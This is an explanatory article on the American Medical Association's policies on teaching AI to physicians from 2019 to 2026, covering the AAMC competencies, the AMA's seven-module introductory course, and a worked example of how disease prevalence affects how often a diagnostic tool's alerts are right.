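# The American Medical Association's policy and programs on AI in medical education

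## The 2019 policy on teaching AI to physicians

The American Medical Association (AMA) is the largest organization of physicians in the United States. It lobbies governments and insurers, maintains a code of medical ethics and, by its own account, has worked to improve medical education since its founding in 1847 (American Medical Association, 2019). In recent years that work has extended to artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that reads scans, predicts which patients will get worse or suggests a diagnosis. The AMA has adopted policies on what physicians should learn about such tools and publishes its own courses. Its first policy specifically on teaching AI dates from June 2019 and consists of ten recommendations. Nearly all of them depend on other organizations, because the AMA does not run medical schools and cannot tell them what to teach.

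### How the AMA makes policy, and whom it binds

The House of Delegates sets AMA policy. The American Medical Association (2019) describes it as the organization's "legislative and policymaking body". The delegates represent state medical societies, specialty societies and other groups, and meet every June and November. The American Medical Association (2019) counted 640 seats at the June 2019 meeting.

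Proposals reach the House as resolutions or reports. Delegations submit resolutions, which are short requests that the AMA do or support something. The Board of Trustees and the AMA's standing councils submit reports, which are longer arguments that end in recommendations. A reference committee takes testimony on each proposal, then advises the House to adopt it, amend it, refer it for more study or reject it. The delegates do not always take this advice. For example, one committee in the American Medical Association's *Reports of Reference Committees* (2019) supported a report on how physicians judge their own competence, but the House sent it back for more work.

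When the House accepts a report, it adopts the recommendations and "files" the rest, so the argument behind a policy does not become policy. The American Medical Association's *Reports of the Council on Medical Education* (2019) reproduce a rule under which a policy typically lapses after ten years unless the House acts to keep it. Reaffirming or amending a policy restarts the ten-year period.

An adopted policy commits only the AMA, and other organizations mostly control what American doctors learn. The faculty of each medical school design its curriculum. The Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME) accredits schools that grant the MD degree, and the Commission on Osteopathic College Accreditation accredits osteopathic schools. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) sets requirements for residency and fellowship, the years of supervised practice after medical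 school. Two national boards of examiners write the licensing exams, state medical boards issue the licenses, and specialty boards certify physicians in fields such as surgery or pediatrics. Doctors then choose continuing medical education (CME) courses from many providers, subject to the requirements of their state or specialty board.

The American Medical Association (AMA) contributed to the Flexner Report of 1910, the survey that reshaped American medical schools, and helped form the Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME), which it sponsors. It also runs one of the three major credit systems for continuing medical education (CME). These roles give the AMA a better hearing than most lobby groups get, but its House of Delegates cannot set accreditation standards by vote.

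### "Augmented intelligence" and the policy of 2018

The AMA adopted its first AI policy, H-480.940, in June 2018. According to the American Medical Association's *Augmented Intelligence (AI) in Health Care* (2019), the House of Delegates adopted an amended version of the Board of Trustees' recommendations in place of a resolution from the American Academy of Pediatrics. The AMA's press release said the association would use its work on digital health to help set priorities for AI, involve practicing physicians in designing and testing tools, and promote tools with clinical validation, transparency, privacy protections and safeguards against bias. It would also explore legal questions such as liability and encourage education about the "promise and limitations" of health care AI for patients, physicians, medical students, other health professionals and administrators. The House did not distinguish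 between the educational needs of these groups or specify who would teach them.

In AMA documents, "AI" usually stands for *augmented* intelligence. The AMA's planning council defines this as a view of artificial intelligence that emphasizes its assistive role, with a design that "enhances human intelligence rather than replaces it". The term refers to how software is meant to be used rather than to a separate kind of software. An image classifier that flags a shadow on a mammogram is augmented intelligence if a radiologist makes the decision, but the same program could run without a radiologist. A year later, the AMA's education council complicated the term by quoting Patel and colleagues, who argue that technologies "do not merely augment, enhance or expedite performance" but change how people carry out a task. At a later annual meeting, MDedge reported, delegates debated a resolution to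 make "augmented intelligence" the preferred term and postponed the decision.

### From a Maryland resolution to ten recommendations

The education policy began in 2018, when Maryland's delegation proposed that the AMA encourage medical schools to update their curricula to introduce students to robotics and AI, and to give students access to resources such as cloud computing. Most speakers at the hearing supported the idea. Opponents argued that such teaching belongs in residency, because many of the tools serve a single specialty. The House of Delegates referred the resolution to the Council on Medical Education, which reviews education policy and recommends it to the House. The Council was already planning a report on AI across all of physician training.

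That report, Council on Medical Education Report 4, distinguishes teaching someone to use a particular AI product from teaching how the technology works or how to judge whether it suits a patient. A resident can quickly learn where a sepsis alert appears on the screen, but learning when to doubt it takes longer and involves questions about the data behind it and the patients on whom its makers tested it. The Council also worried that doctors would lose skills as software took over cognitive tasks, that bedside manner would suffer, and that AI would widen existing gaps in health.

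The draft in the American Medical Association's *Reference Committee C* (2019) papers had seven recommendations on AI. In June 2019, the AMA's House of Delegates adopted a version with ten, adding two on unequal access and one on physicians' oversight of AI development. The ten recommendations replaced Maryland's resolution and became Policy H-295.857. The delegates also reaffirmed an older policy on lifelong learning, in which the AMA encourages schools and residency programs to teach and evaluate skills such as judging the quality of data and spotting bias.

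H-295.857 comes up for review in 2029 unless the House acts on it sooner. Such reviews are routine. For example, the American Medical Association's *Final Report of Reference Committee C* (2026) includes one covering policies from 2016.

### What the AMA encourages, and from whom

The AMA encourages accrediting and licensing bodies to study how their standards should address AI. In 2019, the Council found no mention of AI in the LCME's standards, the osteopathic equivalents or the ACGME's common requirements for residencies. The closest requirement was a general one, that medical schools develop students' capacity for self-directed learning, including appraisal of "the credibility of information sources". Schools could teach AI under that requirement but did not have to. The licensing exams did not specifically cover AI, and no member board of the American Board of Medical Specialties required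 education in it for continuing certification.

The AMA encourages specialty societies and boards to consider producing educational modules for their own fields. This partly answers the objection from the 2018 hearing, since radiologists and psychiatrists will encounter different tools.

The AMA encourages institutions to be "deliberative" about when to teach AI-assisted technologies, taking account of established treatments and of what they may need to remove from the curriculum to make room. Making room is probably the hardest practical problem in the policy, because a school has a fixed number of weeks and departments defend the hours they already have. The Council quoted the medical educator Peter Densen, who put the doubling time of medical knowledge at 50 years in 1950 and 3.5 years in 2010, and projected 73 days for 2020. Those numbers deserve some suspicion, since the 2020 figure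 was a forecast and the growth of all medical knowledge is a poor guide to how much a given doctor needs. But Densen's conclusion that schools cannot cope by adding material or time indefinitely does not depend on them.

*Reimagining Medical Education in the Age of AI* (Wartman and Combs, 2019), which the Council cited, went further than the House. It proposed rebuilding the curriculum around the management of knowledge rather than adding another lecture. It argued that no human mind can organize all the knowledge available and that physicians must now work with software that generates recommendations. The House told schools that they may have to remove something from the curriculum, but did not suggest what to remove or how to decide.

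The AMA also encourages deans to speed up the hiring of data scientists, engineers and other nonclinicians as faculty, because physicians who trained before these tools existed cannot easily teach them. The Council pointed to a 2015 publication in which 30 percent of the medical students surveyed were interested in clinical informatics, the use of data and computing in care, but could not identify training in it. It also described the Carle Illinois College of Medicine, where a scientist, a clinical scientist and an engineer design every course together. Carle Illinois was a new college with engineering at its center. An older school would have to find the salaries in its existing budget, and the House did not discuss who would pay.

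The House also made a broader recommendation for better training in how to assess, understand and apply data in patient care, at every stage from medical school to practice. Although this recommendation does not mention AI, it is the closest the House came to telling educators what to teach.

The AMA encourages unnamed "stakeholders" to provide materials that help learners guard against spreading bias inadvertently. For example, a hospital's past records may understate the needs of patients who had trouble getting appointments. A model trained on those records may rate similar patients as low risk, and a doctor who trusts the score may then give them less attention, even though nobody intended to discriminate. A physician who knows to ask whose records trained the model has at least some chance of catching the error.

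Three recommendations call for research. One is for research on whether AI instruction improves learning and clinical outcomes. Another is for research on whether students at schools with fewer resources and less access to AI get a worse education. The third is for research on how gaps in AI teaching may affect health in communities that also have fewer resources and less access to the technology. A rural clinic, for example, might lack both AI tools and doctors trained to use them well. The Council also saw that AI might bring instruction and care to places that have too little of either, but in 2019 nobody knew which effect would be larger.

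The AMA encourages close collaboration with practicing physicians, and oversight by them, in the development of AI applications. This is an odd provision for an education policy, and it largely repeats a point from 2018. The AMA seems to have been unsure why it was included. Its press release describes physicians' involvement in developing "educational materials on AI", which is not what the House adopted.

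### Encouragement as an instrument

All ten recommendations begin with the word "encourage". Often the action encouraged is itself tentative, as when accreditors are encouraged to *study* and specialty societies to *consider*. The House set no deadline, chose no measure of success and did not require the AMA to report on the results. In its draft, the Council estimated that carrying out its recommendations would cost $1,000. Failure would be hard to identify, since a few letters to the right organizations would arguably satisfy the text.

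The AMA's description of the policy also differs from the policy itself. According to the press release, the policy aims to educate physicians on how AI works and how to evaluate its "applicability, appropriateness, and effectiveness". That language comes from the body of the Council's report, which the House filed. None of the ten recommendations directly asks medical schools to teach this material. Maryland's original resolution, though vague, did ask the AMA to press schools to increase students' exposure to AI.

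The case for restraint is serious, because the AMA had no authority to order any of this and little evidence on which to base an order. The Council cited a search by Kolachalama and Garg for papers from 2010 to 2017 on machine learning and graduate medical education. They found 16, none of them about teaching machine learning to medical professionals. The Council had incomplete information about current practice. It listed programs at Duke, Stanford, New York University and elsewhere, but some of these were laboratories that build AI tools. Its main national figures covered computer simulators in subjects such as anatomy, which are teaching aids and need not involve AI. A detailed syllabus would also have become outdated quickly, because chatbots based on large language models reached the general public only a few years later.

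These arguments only partly excuse the 2019 policy. The appendix to the Council's report reprints a telemedicine policy in which the AMA encourages the LCME and the ACGME by name to include core competencies in their training. It also reprints a simulation policy under which the AMA reviews accreditors' requirements every five years. The AMA had no more authority over those subjects than over AI. Thin evidence may explain why the House did not ask for AI competencies in 2019, but it does not explain why the policy had no review date, which the delegates could have set because it would have bound only the AMA.

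The AMA was then starting a five-year, $15 million grant program for innovation in residency training, and the House of Delegates could also have asked for some of that money to go to the missing research on AI teaching.

At the same meeting, the House adopted a separate, more firmly worded policy on regulation, payment and liability. According to the American Medical Association's *Augmented intelligence in health care* (2019), the AMA opposes mandates to use AI as a condition of licensure or payment, and holds that developers of autonomous clinical systems must accept liability for their failures. That policy makes demands of governments, insurers and companies on behalf of the AMA's members. Demands in the education policy would have fallen on medical schools and the profession itself, and there the delegates settled for encouragement. The AMA did not announce that it would itself write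 model learning objectives for AI until November 2025, in the American Medical Association's *AMA adopts policy to advance AI literacy in medical education*.

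## The 2025 AI literacy policy and the competencies it depends on

On November 17, 2025, the AMA's House of Delegates, meeting in National Harbor, Maryland, adopted Resolution 307, which New Jersey's delegation had proposed. Under the resolution, the AMA is to write model learning objectives for AI and teaching materials to go with them. The 2019 recommendations had left that kind of work to others.

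*Boost health AI training across medical education continuum* (Henry, 2025) reports that New Jersey's resolution cited peer-reviewed studies and surveys from several specialties. According to these sources, trainees were already using AI tools and expected them to play a part in future care. Medical students and residents also wanted formal teaching on ethics, reducing bias, evaluating tools and fitting them safely into clinical work. This is good evidence of demand but much weaker evidence for any particular course, because a resident's wish to learn about bias does not show that a lecture on it would help her catch it.

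A reference committee recommended the resolution with amendments, and the House adopted an amended text. The House also replaced "artificial intelligence" in New Jersey's title with "augmented intelligence", the AMA's preferred term. The adopted title, in the AMA's *2025 Interim Meeting Memorial Resolutions* (2025), still refers to integrating AI literacy into "UME, GME, and CME" (medical school, residency and continuing education), but the adopted text contains no request for schools or residency programs to do so.

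The committee was wary of mandates at that meeting. Its report, which appears in the same volume as the AMA's *Final Report of Reference Committee B* (2025), describes an argument over whether residency programs must publish their eligibility rules for graduates of foreign medical schools. The Council on Medical Education and others objected to the word "mandatory" because nobody could enforce such a requirement. The committee replaced it with "universal", partly to protect the AMA's relations with the organizations involved. A requirement to teach AI would also be difficult to enforce, whether or not anyone raised this in the debate on Resolution 307.

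The AMA filed the 2025 AI literacy policy under H-295.857, the number of the 2019 policy. If the addition counts as an amendment, the next routine review moves from 2029 to 2035.

### The four directives

The House told the AMA to "develop and disseminate" model learning objectives and curricular toolkits. A learning objective describes what a student should be able to do after a lesson, for example, explain why a model built on one hospital's records may fail at another. A toolkit would normally contain cases, slides and test questions, so that teachers don't have to start from scratch. Both must fit existing AMA policy and the principles of the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), which represents US and Canadian medical schools and teaching hospitals.

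The policy also directs the AMA to collaborate with medical organizations "to recognize AI literacy elements where appropriate". This is the vaguest of the four directives. The delegates did not name the organizations or say what form recognition should take. It could mean a certificate, credit toward board certification or a line in an accreditation standard.

The easiest directive to satisfy is the one to support continuing medical education on AI to "upskill the current workforce". When the delegates voted, the AMA already offered a free seven-part introductory series from ChangeMedEd, its initiative on new approaches to physician training.

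Finally, the AMA is to advocate for funding and faculty development so that schools and programs can "implement and evaluate" AI training. In 2019 the House did not address who would pay for new teachers. In 2025 the AMA still expects others to pay, but it has agreed to ask them for the money. Funding for evaluation matters too, because if the money covered only courses, nobody would know whether they work.

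The main change since 2019 is that the AMA now has duties of its own. An outsider could check whether the objectives and toolkits exist, but the AMA could carry out the other directives with a few meetings and letters.

The House again set no deadline and asked for no progress report in Resolution 307, although it set due dates for reports on other subjects at the same meeting. According to the AMA, delegates ordered a study of physician pay with a report due in November 2026, and asked for reports by June 2026 on the AMA's campaign against Medicaid cuts and on its ethics fellowships.

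The American Medical Association's announcement of the policy was more ambitious than the policy's text. The association said the policy would work through "standardized training in medical school", and its chief executive, John Whyte, spoke of an urgent need for a standardized educational framework. But the text relies on model objectives, which standardize teaching only where schools choose to use them.

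### Delivery by December 2026

A year after the vote, there was no public sign that the AMA had released the model objectives or toolkits. It also does not appear to have published a status report on the resolution, though the House had not asked for one.

A year is not long for this kind of work, and the AMA had a decent reason to wait. The AAMC was preparing a national list of AI competencies for release in fall 2026, and objectives written before then might have conflicted with it. It is unclear whether the AMA was waiting for the list.

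The AMA also had a new office that could take on the job, the Center for Digital Health and AI, which it launched in October 2025, a month before the delegates voted. The AMA listed the center's purposes as bringing physicians' expertise into the design of digital tools, strengthening education and training, and advancing policy and regulation. At an education session during the November meeting, Whyte said he believed the center would be one of his most important initiatives. But Resolution 307 does not assign the objectives to the center or to anyone else on the AMA's staff.

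By the following June, the AMA's news service was describing the center's work as helping physicians shape how AI "is developed, implemented, and regulated", without mentioning education. That sentence alone is weak evidence, but it fits the rest of the article, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026), in which most of the new policies concern insurers, developers and regulators.

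### Training clauses in the policies of 2026

Three of the policies that the House adopted in June 2026 deal with physicians' training.

The most practical part of the policy concerns clinical notes. Many doctors now use software that drafts the note of a visit, and an error in the draft can enter the medical record and affect later care. The delegates declared that training "is highly recommended" before anyone uses AI in the record. It should cover the software's benefits and the potential harms in AI-generated documents. This rightly puts training before use, which the AMA's earlier education policy did not do. But the delegates did not specify who should provide the training or whether a hospital should withhold the software from doctors who skip it.

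A report from the AMA's Council on Science and Public Health led to a clause on evidence. The council was worried about decision-support tools whose reasoning doctors cannot inspect, and about confabulation, in which a model produces plausible but false statements. The House responded by encouraging medical educators to teach how evidence-based medicine applies when a doctor uses such a tool. It also told the AMA to promote transparency about the sources and grading of the evidence behind a recommendation. The teaching depends on this transparency, because a student who has learned to rank a randomized trial above a case report cannot apply that skill if the software does not show which of them it used.

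The American Academy of Ophthalmology proposed Resolution 003. Before the vote, the AMA's *Specialty and Service Society (SSS) 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) listed it as recommended for adoption, with the specialty societies' support. The House adopted it in the academy's wording, as Henry quotes it. Under the resolution, the AMA will "make efforts to educate physicians" on evidence-based AI tools that can improve their work with nonphysician clinicians through better communication, decision support and workflow.

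Like the 2025 policy, this clause assigns a task to the AMA itself, but the task is closer to teaching doctors to use products than to teaching them to evaluate those products. Resolution 003 asks the AMA to tell physicians about "evidence-based" tools, which presupposes that someone has already established which tools qualify.

At the November 2026 meeting, the focus shifted to what AI itself may do. The AMA's summary of the new policy, headlined "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI", dealt with limits on AI rather than with anyone's training.

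### What the AAMC expects of schools and of learners

A competency is an ability that a learner can demonstrate, rather than a topic that a teacher has covered. A school can cover bias in one lecture, but it can call a student competent only after she has, for example, noticed that a validation study included almost no patients like the one she is treating. Model learning objectives need to be based on an agreed list of such abilities, or each author will choose a different set.

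Resolution 307 refers the AMA to the AAMC's January 2025 principles for the responsible use of AI in medical education. State medical societies were also using the principles. *AI Governance and Medical Education* (2025), a resolution before the Kentucky Medical Association in August, cited the principles to support putting trainees on AI committees and having them help design teaching modules.

The principles cover how institutions should teach. The AAMC's curriculum principle, *Develop Curricula Through Interdisciplinary Collaboration*, recommends that schools involve learners, computer scientists and ethicists alongside physicians. It recommends that everyone learn the foundations of machine learning, how to interpret a model's output, and how to assess its accuracy and limits. Specialties would then add their own material: image interpretation and triage for radiologists, preoperative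 risk assessment for surgeons, and outbreak modeling for public health. The AAMC also recommended that all physicians learn the basics of using AI to document visits. The AMA recommended training for that purpose a year and a half later.

The principles are also stricter about testing than any AMA policy. The AAMC wants standard rubrics and realistic scenarios in which a learner must use an AI tool in a clinical decision while recognizing its limitations, so a multiple-choice test alone would not be enough.

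The competencies are a separate, later product and describe the learner instead of the school. The AAMC recruited a volunteer working group through an open call for its *Artificial Intelligence Competencies Across the Learning Continuum* project, which the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation partly funded. The group was to review the literature and draft a list of competencies. Comments would then come from focus groups and a modified Delphi process, in which participants rate successive drafts until they largely agree. The AAMC has since published the result as *AI Competencies Across the Learning Continuum*, a national framework for "safe, effective, and responsible AI use" at every stage of medical training.

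The project has three broad aims for learners. They should share a foundation in core AI concepts, which would include the difference between a fixed rule and a prediction learned from data. They should understand the ethical, legal and professional consequences of using AI in care, such as a doctor's obligations to a patient whose words a program is recording. They should also be able to use and evaluate AI tools while working with other health professionals, data scientists and hospital administrators.

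The AAMC placed the list in a series that already covers patient safety and telehealth. It intends the series to guide curricula and "formative" assessment, which gives learners feedback to help them improve rather than deciding whether they pass. Schools may use the list for stricter purposes, but the AAMC did not design it as a licensing standard.

The delegates voted before the competencies existed, so they required only that the AMA's objectives align with the principles. The AMA could therefore follow the policy and still publish objectives that differ from the national competencies, which would leave schools with two sets to reconcile. The sensible course is for the AMA to build on the competencies, although the policy does not require it.

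### How an ability should grow during training

Many proposals do not account for how the same ability means different things in a first-year student and in a doctor who has practiced for twenty years. *AI-PACE* (McGrath, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 articles, selected from 643 records, on AI curricula and competencies in US medical training. It found mainly short courses, concentrated in specialties such as radiology and ophthalmology, and little for general physicians. One three-day course for radiology residents raised their confidence and self-rated knowledge, but *AI-PACE* warns that such knowledge decays without reinforcement. A consensus study on medical students defined what to teach but not how the skills should develop afterward.

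Their own framework spreads the teaching over a whole career. Take the ability to judge a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection:

| Stage | What the learner should be able to do |
|---|---|
| Early medical school | Explain that the alert is a probability drawn from patterns in data and may be wrong |
| Clinical years of medical school | Interpret the tool's sensitivity (the share of real cases it catches) and appraise it on rounds |
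| Residency | Check the alert against the patient before acting on it |
| Independent practice | Help decide whether the hospital should use the tool, and oversee it afterward |

The stages come from McGrath and colleagues, but the sepsis tool is only an illustration. McGrath and colleagues would teach the earliest material inside existing courses such as biostatistics, which partly addresses the problem of full timetables.

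They also found that existing frameworks neglect attitudes, especially how much to trust a tool. Residents can err by following a wrong alert or by dismissing a correct one, and a course that teaches only skepticism will produce more of the second error. McGrath and colleagues suggest that clinicians assess AI output as they would a junior colleague's work, which requires knowing where it tends to fail. Supervisors also have to decide whether a trainee has enough clinical judgment to make that assessment.

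This design is plausible but has not yet been tested. One person screened the articles, and the review did not try to measure whether existing curricula work. This weakness is common in the literature, where most lists of AI competencies rest on expert opinion about what doctors should know.

### How many schools teach AI, and whether they must

A survey by the AAMC and its osteopathic counterpart found that the share of MD- and DO-granting schools in the United States and Canada that include AI in their curricula rose from 53 percent in 2023 to 77 percent in 2024. The figures do not cover residency programs. They also do not measure hours of instruction, so a school with a single lecture on AI may count the same as one with a required course.

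Medical schools' approaches to AI vary a great deal. The AAMC's *Medical schools move from worrying about AI to teaching it* describes a new elective at George Washington University and a doctoral program in AI and medicine at Harvard. At the University of Virginia, students practice using AI to diagnose fictitious patients and plan their treatment. An elective reaches only the students who choose it, who were probably already interested. The Virginia exercise is closer to what a competency requires, because students have to do something a teacher can watch.

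Teachers are a limiting factor in AI education. McGrath and colleagues point out that younger faculty members are often keen on AI but may avoid classes in which their students could outpace them. A group of medical educators has written a separate set of competencies for teachers, the AAMC's *CGEA Artificial Intelligence Framework for Educators*, which shaped a national series of webinars. The AMA promised to seek funding for this kind of faculty development.

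Medical schools were not required to teach AI in 2019, and a requirement is still hard to find. The AAMC now lists alignment with accreditation standards among the aims of its competencies project, but it cites no standard that requires AI teaching and no exam that tests it. The AAMC and the AMA jointly sponsor the LCME, so the competencies have an obvious route into the standards for MD programs. Until an accreditor adopts the competencies, schools seem to risk little by ignoring them.

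### The argument for faster change

Some educators consider the present pace too slow. The AAMC's *As AI takes on a bigger role in medical care* (2026) reports that three speakers at the association's annual meeting on November 7, 2026, urged school leaders to quickly change what and how they teach, and to concentrate on physicians' distinctively human skills. The speakers were Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco; Marc Triola, a senior associate dean at New York University's medical school; and Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health. They were hardly a neutral sample, since Singhal's employer sells AI products for health care and Wachter had just written a largely favorable book on the subject.

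In an interview before the meeting, the AAMC's *Artificial intelligence in medical education*, Wachter argues that medical students are betting on what a physician's life will be like in 30 years, which nobody knows, so they need to learn what the tools can and cannot do and how to adapt when they change. He also names material that schools could drop, which the AMA's delegates have never done. He would stop requiring students to memorize the Krebs cycle (the sequence of reactions by which cells release energy) or the mechanisms of ten different seizure drugs, but would keep diagnostic reasoning, "at least for now".

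Wachter is more cautious about giving students the tools themselves. Doctors who rely on software may lose skills, and students may never acquire them, which he calls "never-skilling". Writing a note by hand forces a student to organize what the patient said and may remind her of a question she forgot to ask. A program that writes the note removes that work, so Wachter would have students learn to write notes before anyone turns on the software, even where it clearly benefits an experienced doctor.

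Wachter wants students to produce their own differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms, before they use AI. This partly conflicts with the framework from McGrath and colleagues, who would have students in their clinical years use AI for that task. The two positions are compatible if the software critiques the student's answer only after the student gives it, and Wachter would like developers to build this kind of tool. Most of the difficulty is practical, because students can get the answer on their phones at any time.

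Wachter would first test what students can do without AI, then gradually let them use it as a copilot. A competency list that covers only what students can do with AI would miss those who cannot manage when the system is down or wrong. For practicing clinicians, he suggests switching the tools off from time to time, or programming them to prompt doctors for their opinion before giving an answer.

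## The introductory AI course and ChangeMedEd's other materials

The AMA's free introductory course, *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, has seven short modules on AMA Ed Hub, the association's online platform for courses and continuing-education credit. ChangeMedEd developed it with the University of Michigan's DATA-MD (Data Augmented, Technology Assisted Medical Decision Making) team. The AMA aims the course at medical students but also recommends it to residents, practicing physicians, other health professionals and teachers who need to catch up.

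The AMA released the modules in stages. The first was probably out by January 18, 2024, the date on *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care*, a listing from Eastern Virginia Medical School (EVMS) that matches the module in title, aims and credit. All seven were online by August 2024, when Kimberly Lomis, the physician who leads ChangeMedEd, described them in the AMA's *Application of Artificial Intelligence in medical education* (2024) as a starting point for schools. Henry (2025), in *Doctors’ use of AI up dramatically. Here’s the CME they need*, put the series at 3.5 credits, though the AMA's figures for the individual modules add up to 4. Each credit represents about an hour of study.

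DATA-MD also has a longer course of its own, the University of Michigan's *Data Augmented Technology Assisted Medical Decision Making*, which takes about 12 hours and concentrates on diagnosis. Its syllabus shows in more detail how the team teaches the subject.

### How models learn from data

The first module explains how machine learning differs from ordinary programming, in which a person writes the rules. In machine learning, a program derives a pattern from examples that developers give it. Smith's *How health care AI models are developed* describes three data sets that learners must tell apart. Developers fit the model to a training set, adjust its settings on a tuning set, and measure its performance on test data they have held back. If the training set includes test patients, the test will overstate the model's performance.

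Learners then practice on a model that predicts coronary artery disease. They ask whether the study's design was appropriate and whether the developers checked the model against a gold standard, the best available way to establish who has the disease. They also ask about external validation, which means testing the model on patients from somewhere other than where the training data came from.

The second module covers the main methods of machine learning, and Smith's *AI models are reshaping medicine. Here's how they learn* describes its examples. In supervised learning, the model trains on data that includes the answers, such as whether each patient had cardiovascular disease. In unsupervised learning, the data has no answers, and the model looks for groups, such as patients with autism whose conditions develop in similar ways. In reinforcement learning, the model looks for the sequence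 of actions that earns the highest reward. In the sepsis treatment example, the reward is one if the patient recovers and zero if the patient dies, and the model works out how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to recommend at each step.

In the last example, a model trained on old records may wrongly identify a useful drug as harmful, because doctors give more drugs to sicker patients.

### How to judge a diagnostic tool

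The third module is the most useful in the series because it comes closest to a decision that doctors face. In it, a physician is considering software that screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can lead to blindness. Learners read a real study of an algorithm that detects the condition in photographs of the retina, and they ask the questions doctors already learn to ask about drug trials. According to Smith, in *Using AI in diagnosis means scrutinizing each tool. Here’s how*, they have to determine what the results were, whether the results are valid, and whether they would help the physician's own patients.

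Validity depends first on the data, so a physician should find out which patients and cameras supplied the photographs and who decided which eyes were diseased. The physician should then ask whether the tool would work elsewhere. The module's sample answer is that no definitive conclusion is possible, since performance may vary with imaging systems and patients, but that validation in the physician's own setting would justify more confidence. This is a good answer for students, who may expect a published study to settle the question. A large hospital could run the software on old photographs that its own eye specialists have graded. A small clinic probably couldn't, and would have to ask the seller for results from similar clinics.

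The module also teaches learners to interpret measures of diagnostic accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a tool catches, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly leaves unflagged. The likelihood that a flagged patient is ill, called the positive predictive value, can't be determined from these two measures alone because it also depends heavily on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease.

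In this hypothetical example, a tool with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity checks 1,000 patients in each of two clinics.

| | Clinic where 20% have the disease | Clinic where 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 180 | 18 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 2 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| All alerts | 260 | 116 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 69% | 16% |

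The tool works equally well in both clinics. But the second has 980 healthy patients, and a 10 percent error rate among them produces far more alerts than the 20 sick patients do. A physician there should respond to an alert by ordering a better test, not by starting a risky treatment or telling the patient that she has the disease. The absence of an alert is much more informative, because only 2 of the 884 patients the tool clears are ill.

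Overall accuracy does not show any of this. Stanford Medicine warns that accuracy can mislead when a disease is rare. In the second clinic, for example, a program that never raised an alert would be right about 98 percent of the patients but would miss everyone who has the disease.

The Michigan syllabus includes the likelihood ratio, which lets a doctor combine a tool's result with her own judgment. For an alert, it is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, here 90 divided by 10, or 9. The doctor multiplies the odds of disease before the test by that number. In the second clinic the odds go from 20 to 980 up to 180 to 980, which is the same 16 percent. However, if a patient's symptoms already make the disease an even bet, the same alert raises the probability to 90 percent. So the clinic's average is only a starting point, and the history and examination still matter. (The calculation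 assumes that the tool's result is independent of what the doctor already knows, and that its error rates hold in her clinic. Often neither is quite true.)

Which error matters more depends on the disease. Missing a treatable cause of blindness is usually worse than sending a healthy person to an eye specialist, so a screening program may accept many false alarms. But if the specialist has a six-month waiting list, those false alarms delay care for people who need it. Developers can usually trade one error for the other by changing the score at which the software raises an alert, and a physician should ask who chose that score and why.

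Learners finish by asking whether the tool's result would change what they do and whether patients would be better off. Even an accurate tool adds little if a doctor would refer every patient with diabetes for an eye examination anyway. A study of old photographs also cannot show whether the tool helps patients keep more of their sight, because that requires comparing care with and without it.

### From prognosis to precision health

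The fourth module applies similar reasoning to predictions. A 67-year-old man is in the hospital with a flare-up of chronic lung disease, and software warns that he may deteriorate within 12 hours. *Choosing the right AI model for prognostication, treatment* (Smith, 2024) describes how learners assess the study behind the warning. Using questions from PROBAST, a standard tool for finding bias in studies of prediction models, they ask whether the researchers defined deterioration in advance, measured it without knowing the patients' risk factors, and recorded those factors in the same way for everyone. The last question matters because nurses may check vital signs more often when a patient worries them. A model may then partly be predicting from the nurses' concern, and would add less than it seems to.

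The fifth module, on practical applications, introduces five areas of competence. *Health care AI is no longer theoretical. It's totally practical* (Smith, 2024) presents them as questions: what a tool is, why to use it, when and where, how, and what side effects to manage. Asking about side effects suits doctors, who already think about drugs in those terms. But much of the module is promotional. It presents faster trials and more precise care as benefits of AI, and a student who had learned from the third module would want to see studies supporting these claims.

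The sixth module covers ethics and law, including the fact that physicians can be liable for decisions they make with AI (Smith, 2024, *Do these 5 things to ensure AI is used ethically, safely*). The seventh covers precision health, which tailors care to a patient's genes, circumstances and other characteristics. *The future of AI and precision health* (Smith, 2024) identifies unrepresentative data, incomplete medical histories, weak privacy and unequal access to the tools as obstacles. An individual doctor can't carry out most of the proposed remedies, such as merging the data of several very large research cohorts. The module teaches students why a prediction may be less reliable for some patients, but gives them little practice in acting on that knowledge.

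### A course about prediction in a time of chatbots

The AMA's descriptions of the modules discuss programs that classify images, estimate risks or recommend treatments, but do not mention chatbots. The closest topic is in the second module, which includes some material on how computers analyze and generate language. Yet on the page for its 2024 podcast, the AMA directs people looking for "generative AI in medicine courses" to this series.

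The mismatch matters because many trainees now use chatbots and note-writing software. *The Unsupervised Curriculum*, a survey of internal medicine residents at Griffin Hospital, found that 96 percent used AI in clinical work but only 18 percent had received any structured training in it. Most had taught themselves or learned from colleagues. The survey covered only one community hospital, so its results are not nationally representative.

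Garvey (2025) interviewed Dayna Isaacs, a cancer fellow who uses an AI tool to find important clinical trials, for *Resident physicians are using health AI tools. Now what?* Isaacs warned that such tools sometimes make up sources and publications. Lomis told Garvey that many residents can use particular applications but "haven't had the fundamentals". The article ends by recommending the ChangeMedEd series.

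The fundamentals help doctors ask about a chatbot's training data and external validation. But a chatbot has no single sensitivity or specificity, since its answer can change with the wording of the question and can be right about the diagnosis but wrong about the dose. Doctors also need practice in tracing citations, noticing what a drafted note has left out, and keeping patients' details out of systems that their hospital has not approved. Most students would expect an introductory course to cover chatbots. The gap is limited to that course, since, as Henry notes, the AMA has other material on chatbots and language models on Ed Hub.

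### Whether the teaching works

Neither the AMA nor DATA-MD appears to have published an evaluation of its course, though some of the data for one may exist. The University of Michigan surveys learners before and after its course and requires 80 percent on the quizzes for a certificate, and the AMA's modules have knowledge checks. Good quiz scores would show that learners understood the material when they took the quiz, but not whether a resident would question a doubtful alert six months later.

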